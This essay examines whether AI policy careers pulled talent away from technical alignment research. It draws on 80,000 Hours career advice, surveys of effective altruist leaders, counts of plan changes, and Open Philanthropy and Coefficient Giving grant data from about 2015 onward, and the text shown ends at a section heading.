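# Did AI policy careers draw talent away from alignment research?

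## Alignment research, AI policy work and the worry about talent

People who want to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly gone into either alignment research or AI policy work. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. AI policy work, also called AI governance, covers research, advocacy, government service and company policy roles that shape how companies develop AI and how people use it. From about 2017, career advisers and charitable funders concerned with AI risk encouraged people to enter both fields. Some of their colleagues worried that policy was taking capable people that alignment research needed. Others replied that the two fields need different people, or that policy was the better place for those people.

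In arguments about careers, people often use "alignment research" loosely to mean technical AI safety research in general, including work on preventing deliberate misuse.

### What the two jobs involve

In *AI safety technical research*, the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours places technical work on a spectrum. Teams at one end experiment on existing models to find risks and ways to reduce them, while people at the other prove theorems or build mathematical frameworks about systems that do not exist yet.

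A research engineer on the safety team at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models, spends much of the day programming. To find out whether a language model contains information that does not show up in its answers, the engineer might devise an experiment, write code to record what happens inside the model as it processes text, run it, and debate with colleagues whether the result is real. Researchers call this work interpretability, which means working out why a model behaves as it does and explaining it in terms people can understand. As a rough test, DeepMind's team once told applicants that anyone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, and who shared the team's interests, was probably worth an interview. For theoretical research, 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether you could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme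 in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

Policy work is more varied. 80,000 Hours counts six kinds: government jobs, research on policy and strategy, policy work inside AI companies, advocacy and lobbying, outside auditing of AI systems, and international coordination. One example is a staff member on the US Senate's Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles AI research and industry standards. Senators don't have time to become experts on everything they vote on, so they rely on people they trust. The staffer reads the competing proposals, briefs senators on them, and helps write the bill, including wording that has to hold up when an agency enforces it.

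According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, people who work on AI policy in government need to understand roughly how AI systems work but don't need to be leading machine-learning researchers. Knowing which agency does what and being liked and trusted matter as much as subject knowledge. Some barriers to entry are also unrelated to ability, since most federal jobs require US citizenship and jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan.

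Engineering and policy jobs do not obviously draw on the same people, since many who could do one well would be poor at the other or miserable in it. The two fields overlap in technical AI governance, which is policy work that needs technical expertise, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or designing ways to verify rules on computing power. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, started a programme to test the abilities of new models, which later became a separate organisation, METR. 80,000 Hours has described this testing as a kind of AI governance in one guide and as technical safety research in another. An interpretability researcher who goes to work on such tests could therefore be counted as either leaving alignment research or staying in it.

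Moving from alignment research into policy is also easier than moving the other way. 80,000 Hours tells technical researchers that they may be able to move into governance later, since governance work often benefits from technical training that most people lack. A congressional staffer who wanted to move into alignment research would first have to learn how to do it.

### One small community

In the early years, people in both fields came largely from the same few institutions. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, under a different name, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had decided that aligning such a system with human values would be a serious problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. By MIRI's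 own account, it was the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning and AI led to LessWrong, a web forum that became a gathering place for alignment researchers. MIRI's leaders grew pessimistic about alignment research in 2020, shifted much of their effort to public communication in 2023, and launched a technical governance programme in 2024.

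Many of the recruits came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good, using evidence and calculation, and then commit their money or careers to them. Its early projects included malaria bednets and deworming, but some members came to think that AI might cause a catastrophe large enough to make it a more pressing cause. 80,000 Hours grew out of this movement. Two students, Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill, started it in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the number of working hours in a typical career. It has ranked the risks from powerful AI as its top problem since 2016 and has put most of its effort there since 2025.

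Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017. Its staff had started funding AI safety in 2015 and supported both technical and governance work. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025).

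Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it is the biggest funder of 80,000 Hours. The same donors therefore funded both the advisers who talked to students about their careers and some of the employers who hoped to hire those students.

Why did so many people come this way? Partly because there were few other ways to come. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment as "very fringe". Government science agencies had little appetite for it either. Effective altruists took the subject seriously early and had money to spend on it. They also treated the choice of a career as a moral question, which meant that a student who came to a discussion group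 out of curiosity could leave with a reading list and a contact. (Transformer is itself a Coefficient Giving grantee, though the article is hardly flattering to the people its funder supports.)

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups merged into a single community, which sustains itself partly through web forums and career advice. Its members then spread into the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. On this account, alignment researchers and policy workers often come through the same community and choose different careers only at a late stage.

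Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, and Catherine Brewer, who went into AI governance, seem to have followed similar paths until the age of about twenty. Nanda got involved with the effective altruism group at Cambridge and had a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser in his second year. Brewer found 80,000 Hours before university, helped run events for the Oxford group, argued with friends there about AI safety, and went on through two fellowships to a governance job at Open Philanthropy. Both stories come from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, in which Asya collected accounts from people who now work on AI risk. Asya funds recruitment and training programmes at Coefficient Giving and acknowledges having picked the examples, so they don't show how common this route was. Asya thinks it was more common before 2023 than it is now, when more people come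 to AI safety directly.

This does not describe everyone who works on AI policy. 80,000 Hours warns people entering the US government that most of their colleagues there will not prioritize AI safety. The common pool consisted of people who already worried about advanced AI and were prepared to choose a career because of it.

### The worry, and two complaints that resemble it

The worry, in its simplest form, was that each capable recruit to AI policy was a possible loss to alignment research. Alignment researchers were few, and policy organisations recruited from the same pool of able, mostly young people worried about AI, often through the same advisers. Trevor Levin's *Even more early-career EAs should try AI safety technical research* (2022; "EAs" are effective altruists) is the clearest written version, though Levin withdrew his conclusion in May 2023.

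People who value policy work can still have this worry. They may think a good Senate staffer is very valuable but would have been more valuable on an alignment team. This distinguishes the worry from two other complaints that people often make alongside it.

One worry is that policy work is futile. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that a lot of research on AI governance may prove useless. Laws can also fail to address the main cause of a problem. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the US opioid epidemic, on which Congress passed major legislation in 2016 and 2018. Those laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, and deaths kept rising through 2022. If AI policy turns out like that, someone who spends ten years on it will have wasted that time, but alignment research loses out only if that person would otherwise have been doing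 it.

The other complaint is that policy work does harm. Advocates can provoke a backlash, or tie AI safety to one political camp so that the other dismisses it. Officials can give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is. They can also hold back technology that would do a lot of good. Someone who believed this would want fewer people in AI policy even if alignment research had all the staff it could use. Technical safety research faces the same complaint. 80,000 Hours lists the risk of doing harm as the most important drawback of a career in that field too, where some people think that certain research strategies make matters worse.

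Evidence for either complaint would make any loss to alignment more regrettable, but it would not show that a loss occurred. Nor does a successful policy career show that alignment lost nothing by it. If policy was the better use of a person's time, alignment may well have lost a researcher, though the world may have gained.

### Counterfactuals and comparative advantage

An example about mowing a lawn illustrates two ideas that run through the dispute. It comes from Greg Mankiw's introductory economics textbook, and a reader quoted it in the comments on *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*. Suppose that the basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, faster than anybody else, but could earn $30,000 in the same time by filming a television commercial. Suppose also that a neighbour would need four hours to mow the lawn and could otherwise earn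 an ordinary hourly wage.

The counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise. If James mows the lawn himself, it gets cut a couple of hours sooner than if the neighbour had done it. He has added very little, and he has given up the chance to make a commercial.

A person's comparative advantage is the work they are best at relative to the other people available and the other work that needs doing. James is better at mowing than the neighbour, but the neighbour has the comparative advantage in mowing because the neighbour gives up much less by doing it.

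80,000 Hours, in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, worked through a version for charitable jobs. Two people, Carlie and Dave, could each do research or outreach, and would produce these amounts of good:

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, both should work there, for a total of 11, and comparative advantage does not matter. Now suppose each role has only one useful place. Carlie in outreach and Dave in research produce 7 + 1 = 8, while the reverse produces 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should therefore do research, although he is worse at it than Carlie and worse at it than he is at outreach.

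The answer also depends on whether people adjust to one another. If Dave will take the outreach place regardless, Carlie adds nothing by joining him and does better in research, where she scores 2. So a gifted mathematician who is also at ease with politicians might rightly choose policy if others can cover the mathematics, but the same choice looks much worse if nobody else will.

People find it hard to judge their own comparative advantage because it depends on the abilities and plans of strangers. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes the common mistake of comparing oneself with one's friends instead of with everyone available. A student whose friends are all brilliant at machine learning may conclude that he should work on policy, even though he would be among the stronger candidates for alignment research in the whole field.

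Counterfactuals are also hard to assess because nobody can observe them. The best evidence is often what people remember planning. Nanda was fairly sure he would go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street, so he probably would have worked there if he had not chosen alignment research. Brewer's case is closer to the one that troubled people, because Brewer was already interested in AI safety and chose governance. But we cannot tell from Asya's account whether Brewer would otherwise have become an alignment researcher.

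How much alignment research loses when people take policy jobs depends on what they would otherwise have done and on who, if anyone, does the research in their place. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to ask an employer how good the next-best candidate is, and what the other candidates would do if they were turned down. In an invented example, ten people take policy jobs. Eight would otherwise have gone into law, finance or other policy work, and two into alignment research. One of those two would have won a post that somebody nearly as good now fills, and the other would have worked on a problem that nobody else has picked up. Alignment research has then lost slightly more than one researcher. If instead eight of the ten would have joined alignment teams, and those teams found nobody to replace them, it would have lost eight.

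## 2015–2019: AI policy becomes a recommended career

### From earning to give to AI policy

In 2015 many effective altruists planned to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. 80,000 Hours thought too many of them were doing so. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* argued that some causes already had money but lacked people who could use it. 80,000 Hours said a cause has a talent gap when one more paid worker with the right skills would bring much more progress than a donation equal to that worker's salary.

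AI safety was one of the examples. Two centres that study threats to humanity's survival, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, had recently raised large grants for safety research, and 80,000 Hours thought they might not fill all the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the field, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which was all it thought the remaining good proposals needed. Higher salaries would not help much, since the skills took years to learn and few people were interested in the research.

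80,000 Hours also listed policy experts among the people in short supply. It did not rank them against AI safety researchers, and at that point it had little reason to, because a banker who left finance for policy probably would not otherwise have become an alignment researcher.

The advice became more specific in June 2017, when Robert Wiblin interviewed Miles Brundage for the first episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (2017). Brundage was a research fellow at FHI who had started out in energy policy in Washington. He thought AI policy was roughly where AI safety had been a few years before, when people could describe the problem but had no concrete research agenda. Safety researchers had since written several agendas, and OpenAI and DeepMind were leading the work on them.

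Brundage also argued that alignment research needed policy work, because a company that knows how to make a system safe may still skimp on precautions if it fears that a rival will get ahead. He wanted arrangements that would reward developers for caution, such as access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power in return for accepting safety monitoring. Policy work also depends on alignment research, because companies and governments will agree to safety measures more readily if researchers find ones that reduce performance only slightly. So even someone who cared only about alignment had a reason to want some good people in policy, though the argument doesn't establish how many.

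That same week Brundage (2017) published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which he wrote with help from 80,000 Hours. He called policy and strategy "just as important" as technical research and said that they had become relatively more neglected, because the number of technical researchers had grown dramatically. He warned that society could handle AI disastrously even if researchers solved the technical problems. Most existing AI policy work was on matters like driverless cars and drones, and he estimated that less than a tenth of it dealt with highly capable future systems.

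Brundage described two common ways into the field, from AI research and from other kinds of policy. He called the move from AI research "a particularly exciting career trajectory". Few people in policy had a strong technical background in AI, and he thought someone who did might sometimes influence the field more through policy than through individual technical projects. His advice was for AI researchers in general, most of whom did not work on alignment. A speech recognition researcher who took it would not have drawn talent away from alignment. But Brundage made no exception for the few who did work on alignment, and they were presumably among the AI researchers most likely to read a guide from 80,000 Hours.

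Carrick Flynn, who also worked on AI policy at FHI, was less encouraging in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. Flynn argued that much practical policy work would have to wait until researchers had worked out the basic questions of AI strategy, so most people, even extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly in the near term. Flynn advised them to build up their abilities and try to reach influential positions, so that they would be ready when clearer policies emerged. Anyone who left alignment research to do this would have stopped contributing to alignment years before they could contribute to policy.

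### AI policy as a priority path

80,000 Hours published *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far* in August 2018. It announced the article to other effective altruists in *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*, describing it as a list of ten "priority paths" in which the right person could do an especially large amount of good. The list included both AI policy and technical AI safety research. 80,000 Hours (2019) later called the article probably its most important release of 2018, because its views on which careers were best had not been clear before.

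A longer article, *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, followed. 80,000 Hours had talked to senior officials, other federal employees and congressional staffers, and concluded that "a significant number of people" should build this expertise. During this work, its staff learned that studying machine learning and then working in an AI lab might be a good way into AI policy. People prepare for alignment research in much the same way, so a student could spend several years preparing for both careers before choosing between them.

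Niel Bowerman, an adviser at 80,000 Hours who specialised in AI policy, asked 134 people in the community what was stopping them from entering the field. The main obstacle was that they knew too little about the concrete options, followed by a lack of credentials and funding. By the end of 2018, Bowerman had advised 46 people on AI policy, about a fifth of everyone who received one-to-one advice that year. 80,000 Hours had no such specialist for technical research, and its *Annual Review* (2019) mentions one only as a possible hire.

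80,000 Hours had meanwhile become more cautious about whom it encouraged to try alignment research. In early 2018 it spoke to leading people in AI safety, who thought a candidate should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten but remained unsure. *Our mistakes* explains that some people it had advised in 2017 were by then following an old recommendation, and that it wasn't confident enough in the new one to tell them to switch. It was reassured that graduate study in machine learning also prepared people well for other careers, including AI policy.

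This is probably the clearest case from these years of 80,000 Hours shifting the balance between alignment research and policy. Alignment lost little if the people below the bar would have contributed little. If the bar was too high, it kept out people who could have done the research, though they might have stayed out even if nobody had recommended policy.

### What leaders said they needed

80,000 Hours partly based its recommendations on surveys of people who ran effective altruist organisations. It collected answers from 38 people for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), mostly at a leaders' forum in Oakland, California, in August 2017. It tried to include at least one person from every organisation with full-time staff that committed effective altruists had founded, and emailed groups that had not come to the forum. It got answers from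 37 people, about two-thirds of those it approached, for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

In both years it asked which skills the respondents' own organisations needed and which the whole community needed. In 2018 respondents could pick up to six skills for each question, looking five years ahead. The table shows how many people picked each of the two skills relevant here.

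| Skill | Whole community, 2017 | Whole community, 2018 | Own organisation, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and policy experts | 23 | 23 | 6 | 7 |
| Machine learning or AI technical expertise | 14 | 19 | 9 | 11 |

In both years, more leaders picked policy expertise than any other skill for the community as a whole. Few picked it for their own organisations, where more wanted technical expertise. Both answers make sense if leaders wanted policy experts to work elsewhere, most obviously in government. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether they meant jobs in government, policy jobs at outside organisations, or entirely new organisations.

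Respondents could pick more than one skill, so the table does not show that they favored policy over alignment. It also does not show how badly they thought the community needed each skill. The categories are broad, so a government and policy expert might work on pandemics or farm animals, and someone with machine-learning expertise might not do alignment research. Some people skipped questions, so we can't read the top figure as 23 out of 38.

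Few respondents came from places that employed alignment researchers. The 2017 group included two people from MIRI, three from FHI and five from Open Philanthropy, alongside staff from animal charities and organisations that promoted effective altruism. In 2018 DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which does alignment research, each had one respondent. None of these organisations had been named in 2017. Their respondents could account for up to three of the five extra votes for technical expertise.

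Respondents may also have considered which skills the community already had. 80,000 Hours suspected that skills such as web development got few votes because plenty of effective altruists had them. Policy may have come top because the movement had many programmers but few people who knew how a government department worked. That would be an argument for recruiting people from politics and law, but a much weaker one for turning a promising alignment researcher into a beginner in policy.

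The Centre for Effective Altruism, which organised the forum, and 80,000 Hours ran another survey around July 2019 and received responses from 33 of 56 people. The answers had changed little. Government and policy experts were still in high demand, and the largest changes did not involve them or machine-learning experts. The biggest was a fall in the perceived need for operations staff, who run an organisation's finances, hiring and offices. Many of the same people had answered in 2018, so the similar results are better evidence that leaders had kept their opinions than that those opinions were right.

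The other constraints that respondents in 2019 mentioned most often were too few managers and too little capacity to take on and train new staff. One said that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better. Such an organisation might not have hired more researchers even if it had had more good applicants.

### What a recruit was worth

80,000 Hours also tried in 2018 to put a dollar value on different careers. It asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to immediately add someone to the community who could get a particular kind of job. Eighteen people answered.

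| Job the person could get | Median | Mean | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $2.5 million | $3.29 million | $350,000 | $8.2 million |
| AI-related job as a senior security staffer in the US government | $2.5 million | $11.83 million | $450,000 | $21.5 million |
| AI strategy research at OpenAI, DeepMind or FHI | $1.43 million | $3.95 million | $190,000 | $10 million |

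Respondents gave the safety researcher and the government staffer the same median value, but the staffer's mean value was more than three times as high. A few very high answers can raise the mean without changing the median. The answers for the staffer totaled about $213 million, against $59 million for the safety researcher, so one respondent who valued the staffer at $154 million more than the researcher could have accounted for the entire difference. Strategy researchers, the other kind of AI policy recruit in the question, had a lower median value than safety researchers and a slightly higher mean.

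I would not put much weight on the means. The medians are better evidence that this group did not consider policy a less valuable use of a capable person. But they aren't enough for a student to choose a field, because the question was about someone who could already get the job. Suppose a student had a one in fifty chance of becoming a senior security staffer and a one in ten chance of becoming a safety researcher. At the median values, the policy attempt would be worth $50,000 and the research attempt $250,000. For a student who was good at politics and weak at mathematics, the policy attempt might be worth more.

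The question was also about adding a new person to the community, whereas the worry was about people moving from alignment to policy. A leader could consistently answer $2.5 million for both jobs and still think that such a move achieved nothing.

80,000 Hours strongly warned that many respondents had answered difficult questions quickly, so the results often represented gut reactions. It also warned that the dollar figures depended on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have imagined that it would cut similar grants that year, and others that it would give up its least valuable spending, perhaps on global health thirty years later. Respondents who imagined the latter would name a much higher price for the same recruit.

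The organisation had more serious doubts about the survey's other figures, which were for the value of keeping recent hires and of getting staff sooner. It later said in *Our mistakes* that it should have been more sceptical about the survey's relevance and should rely less on the figures when justifying its positions. It did not think this changed its core advice.

It also tried to correct the phrase with which it had started. In a clarification of "talent gaps", 80,000 Hours said that fields are rarely short of talent in general. They are short of people with particular skills, and a gap often exists because hardly anyone can fill it. For AI it described four kinds of people:

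- machine-learning researchers who understood AI safety, especially those able to do field-defining work
- people who could run small non-profits or academic institutes
- strategy and policy researchers who could bring order to a field that had not yet settled its basic questions
- people with the policy expertise and standing to hold influential government posts

This list supports the reply that the two fields need different people. Someone who could do field-defining research in machine learning would not usually also have the experience to take an influential government post. Overlap is more plausible among researchers, since someone good at making sense of confused problems might work on either alignment or AI strategy. It is also greater among students, who have not yet developed specialized skills.

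### Did the advice move people?

80,000 Hours counted the career changes it thought it had caused, which it called "plan changes". A change counted only if the person said that they had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then rated the change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, based on how much good they thought it would do and how likely it was to have happened anyway. A rating of 100 typically meant that someone had taken a promising position in a priority path, in significant part because of 80,000 Hours. A rating of 10 often went to someone with roughly a one in ten chance of getting that far.

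| Rating | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Total, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 653 | 632 | 487 | 1,986 |
| 10 | 16 | 50 | 38 | 133 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These totals, from the *Annual Review*, cover every career that 80,000 Hours recommended, including biosecurity and managing effective altruist organisations. When 80,000 Hours sorted its top-rated changes by path, it found that moves into technical AI research had declined, which it attributed to the higher bar it had set rather than to the appeal of policy.

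If all ten people whose career changes were rated 100 in 2018 had gone into AI policy, and all would otherwise have done alignment research, the loss would have been ten researchers. It would have been perhaps four more if a tenth of the 38 people rated 10 eventually succeeded in the same way. The real figure must have been well below that, at least among the changes that 80,000 Hours knew about. The organisation could not count readers who changed direction without telling it. Going from receiving advice to a rating of 100 also took more than a year on average, so many people who took up AI policy after the 2017 guide would not yet have appeared.

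The individual stories are more useful here than the totals, because 80,000 Hours tried to say what each person would have done otherwise. Its reviews of 2018 describe four people who moved towards AI policy or AI governance, or towards the wider security policy that might lead there:

- Cullen, a law student at Harvard, had meant to become a corporate lawyer and donate much of the salary, or else to practise environmental or prison law. An adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions, which led to an internship and then a job at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford.
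- Michael Page had been earning to give as a lawyer. Page became a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and later joined a new think tank that focused on AI policy.
- Caleb W, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government, went to Georgetown University for a master's degree in security studies. Without the advice, Caleb would probably have taken a less prestigious degree at home or stayed in government.
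- Carina Prunkl, who had a doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics, had planned an academic career in the philosophy of physics and went to FHI to work on the ethics and governance of AI.

None of the four appears to have been on the way to alignment research. Prunkl had the closest training, but named philosophy as the alternative. The same reviews describe one person who went into technical work. Zac Kenton was a doctoral student in theoretical physics who switched to AI safety and became a machine-learning researcher at Oxford. The worry was about people like Kenton, who might have gone into either policy or alignment, and he chose alignment.

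This is a sample of only four people, and 80,000 Hours chose them to show donors what it had achieved. It had no particular reason to hide a move from alignment to policy, since it recommended both careers, but such a move would have made a weaker success story than a lawyer's change of career.

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, followed up with some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some credited it with a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that it had overstated its effect on the recorded changes by a factor of two. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours admitted that it had been "overly credulous about how easy it is to cause career changes", and called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. Five changes that it had once rated at 100 or more failed to meet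 its new standard.

If 80,000 Hours had about half the influence it thought, it deserves less credit for building up AI policy and less blame for any loss to alignment. It especially overestimated its influence on people who already had ties to effective altruism, because the community often helps such people change careers anyway. These people were also the most likely to have considered alignment research. Cotra's interviews are therefore compatible with AI policy having drawn people away from alignment, but they suggest that friends, events and employers would have caused much of that shift.

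80,000 Hours may also have influenced people unintentionally. It later concluded that, from about 2017 to 2019, it had given readers the impression that AI was the only long-term problem it cared about. In early 2020 a staff member informally polled several highly engaged effective altruists. They thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times as highly as its staff did. They also thought it wanted about twice as large a share of the community's labour to go into AI as it actually did. People who acted on that impression would have added to the supply of talent for both alignment and AI policy, at the expense of fields like biosecurity.

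## Funders' priorities and the prestige of policy work, from 2017

Career advice can only move people into jobs that exist, and Open Philanthropy paid for many of the jobs in both fields. If it funded policy work more readily than alignment research, people could have chosen policy simply because it had more openings.

### The early grants

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5.6 million over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It hoped that an academic centre would help establish safety research as a field. The same year it gave MIRI $500,000. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2017) explains that the funder decided against a larger sum because it was not convinced by MIRI's approach to AI safety. In October 2017 it gave MIRI another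 $3.75 million over three years.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who would help oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to press for both alignment research and analysis of future policy problems, so the grant cannot be counted wholly as alignment or policy funding. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the funder's AI governance grants, later guessed that between 35% and 90% of the money had in effect supported governance. By his guess, between $3 million and $19.5 million supported everything else OpenAI did, and most of its work at the time was on making AI more capable.

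The largest early policy grant went to Georgetown University in Washington, which received $55 million over five years in January 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET is a think tank that advises the US government on technology and security, and at first it focused mainly on AI. It received another $8 million and $38.9 million in 2021, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

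The table shows these grants alongside the funder's fellowships, by year of award, and leaves out OpenAI. The last column comes from Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, in which Muehlhauser listed every grant up to 2020 that had some governance purpose. The column counts only those he thought were more than 90% for governance.

| Year | Major technical grants | Major policy grants | Number of governance grants |
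|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | CHAI $5.6M, MIRI $0.5M | – | 1 |
| 2017 | MIRI $3.75M | – | 3 |
| 2018 | Doctoral fellowships $1.2M | – | 3 |
| 2019 | Doctoral fellowships $2.3M | CSET $55M | 1 |
| 2020 | Doctoral fellowships $2.3M | – | 14 |
| 2021 | CHAI $12.0M, doctoral fellowships $1.0M | CSET $46.9M | no count |
| 2022 | Doctoral fellowships $1.8M | Policy fellowships $2.9M | no count |

By July 2022, CHAI, MIRI and the doctoral fellows had received a total of about $41 million, including grants to MIRI that the table leaves out. CSET alone had received about $102 million. Counting the whole OpenAI grant as technical would raise the $41 million to $71 million.

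These sums omit many smaller grants in both fields, so they do not show that policy received more overall. A single award could also make up most of a year's total. Muehlhauser wrote that governance spending varied greatly with staff time and the available opportunities. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, a statistical analysis of the funder's records, found that total AI grants rose by about $9 million a year from 2015 to 2021, but so unevenly that the trend could be chance.

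CSET's funding also probably did not reduce the money available for alignment research. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky (2019) explained that Open Philanthropy was holding money in reserve, and that work on the long-term future, including AI safety, was generally less ready to absorb it than other causes. MIRI's 2016 grant was small because Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's research, and declining to fund CSET would not have changed that.

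### Funding since 2022

The case that technical research was underfunded is stronger for the next few years. In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted Open Philanthropy's public AI grants into policy and several kinds of technical work. Excluding evaluations, which test what models can do, technical grants fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and were on track for $11 million in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks made up about two-thirds of the $28 million in technical grants so far that year. Evaluations can also count as technical governance, so how badly alignment funding fared in 2024 depends partly on how they are classified.

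The analyst spent a few hours on the count, classified most grants by their names alone, and warned of errors. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million, far more than the analyst found. Part of the gap arises because the analyst looked only at grants filed under AI risk, and the funder files much of its spending on training and recruitment elsewhere. I would trust the count as evidence that grants for core alignment research fell, but not as a measure of how much they fell.

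Any shift in those years has since reversed. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to the same portfolio in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is its largest AI safety grant and more than CSET's first three grants combined. Redwood Research, another technical group, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

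Coefficient Giving has published no matching total for policy. Its portfolio figure may include some policy funding, since one of its examples is a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and Muehlhauser's governance team helped recommend the renewal. Policy grants continue. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who had been CSET's first director, put the money into a centre for technology and security policy. Trevor Levin, who had once urged more people to try technical research, recommended the gift.

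### How a grant attracts people

Grants pay salaries, and MIRI expected to spend most of its 2017 grant on them, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. Grants can also create new posts, as at CHAI and CSET, and help newcomers see where a first job might lead. One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare its staff and students for important policy roles. A graduate who joined in 2019 could reasonably hope to be in government a few years later. Open Philanthropy wanted the OpenAI grant to do something similar for alignment by improving the career options of people who wanted to do safety research.

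CSET's founders were unlikely recruits for alignment research, so hiring them probably took little talent away from it. Matheny had run the US intelligence community's research agency. The founding team also included a China analyst from the CIA, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, a former Pentagon cyber official and a scholar of cybersecurity. Helen Toner had worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing. The director of data science had the most technical background, but he came from jobs in government and philanthropy.

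A think tank with a data-science team needs junior staff who can program, and a young programmer worried about AI might have gone to an alignment group instead. We can't tell from the founders' biographies how many such people CSET hired.

### Two fellowships

From 2018 to 2022, Open Philanthropy also directly funded doctoral students in machine learning who wanted to make the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research. Each year, fellows received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research expenses, and their tuition and fees, according to Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The five classes cost about $9 million. The programme accepted only seven of more than 180 applicants in 2018 and five of more than 397 in 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*.

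The policy equivalent was open to people with no policy experience. Open Philanthropy offered training, mentorship and a funded placement of six or twelve months in Washington, with a possible second term. The first class of 15 went to federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and some of them worked on biosecurity rather than AI. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* gives the cost of the 2022 cohort as $2.87 million, or about $191,000 each if that cohort was the same 15 people. The 2022 doctoral class cost about $167,000 each over up to five years. The funder therefore paid much more for each year of a person's time in policy, although the policy figure includes running costs and grants to host organisations.

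Open Philanthropy later closed the programme, but the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started with Open Philanthropy's money, runs a similar one. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Horizon's fellows spend a year or two in places such as Senate offices, the Defense Department, RAND and the Brookings Institution, and most have a background in AI or biotechnology. Fellows earn $113,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. Those salaries might well tempt a student comparing them with a $40,000 doctoral stipend, though a doctorate is training and the fairer comparison is with a paid research job.

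Horizon is the programme most likely to have drawn talent from alignment research, because it recruits people with technical knowledge and places them in Washington. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reported in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. But this retention rate doesn't show how many of them turned down alignment research to go into policy.

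### Too few grantmakers

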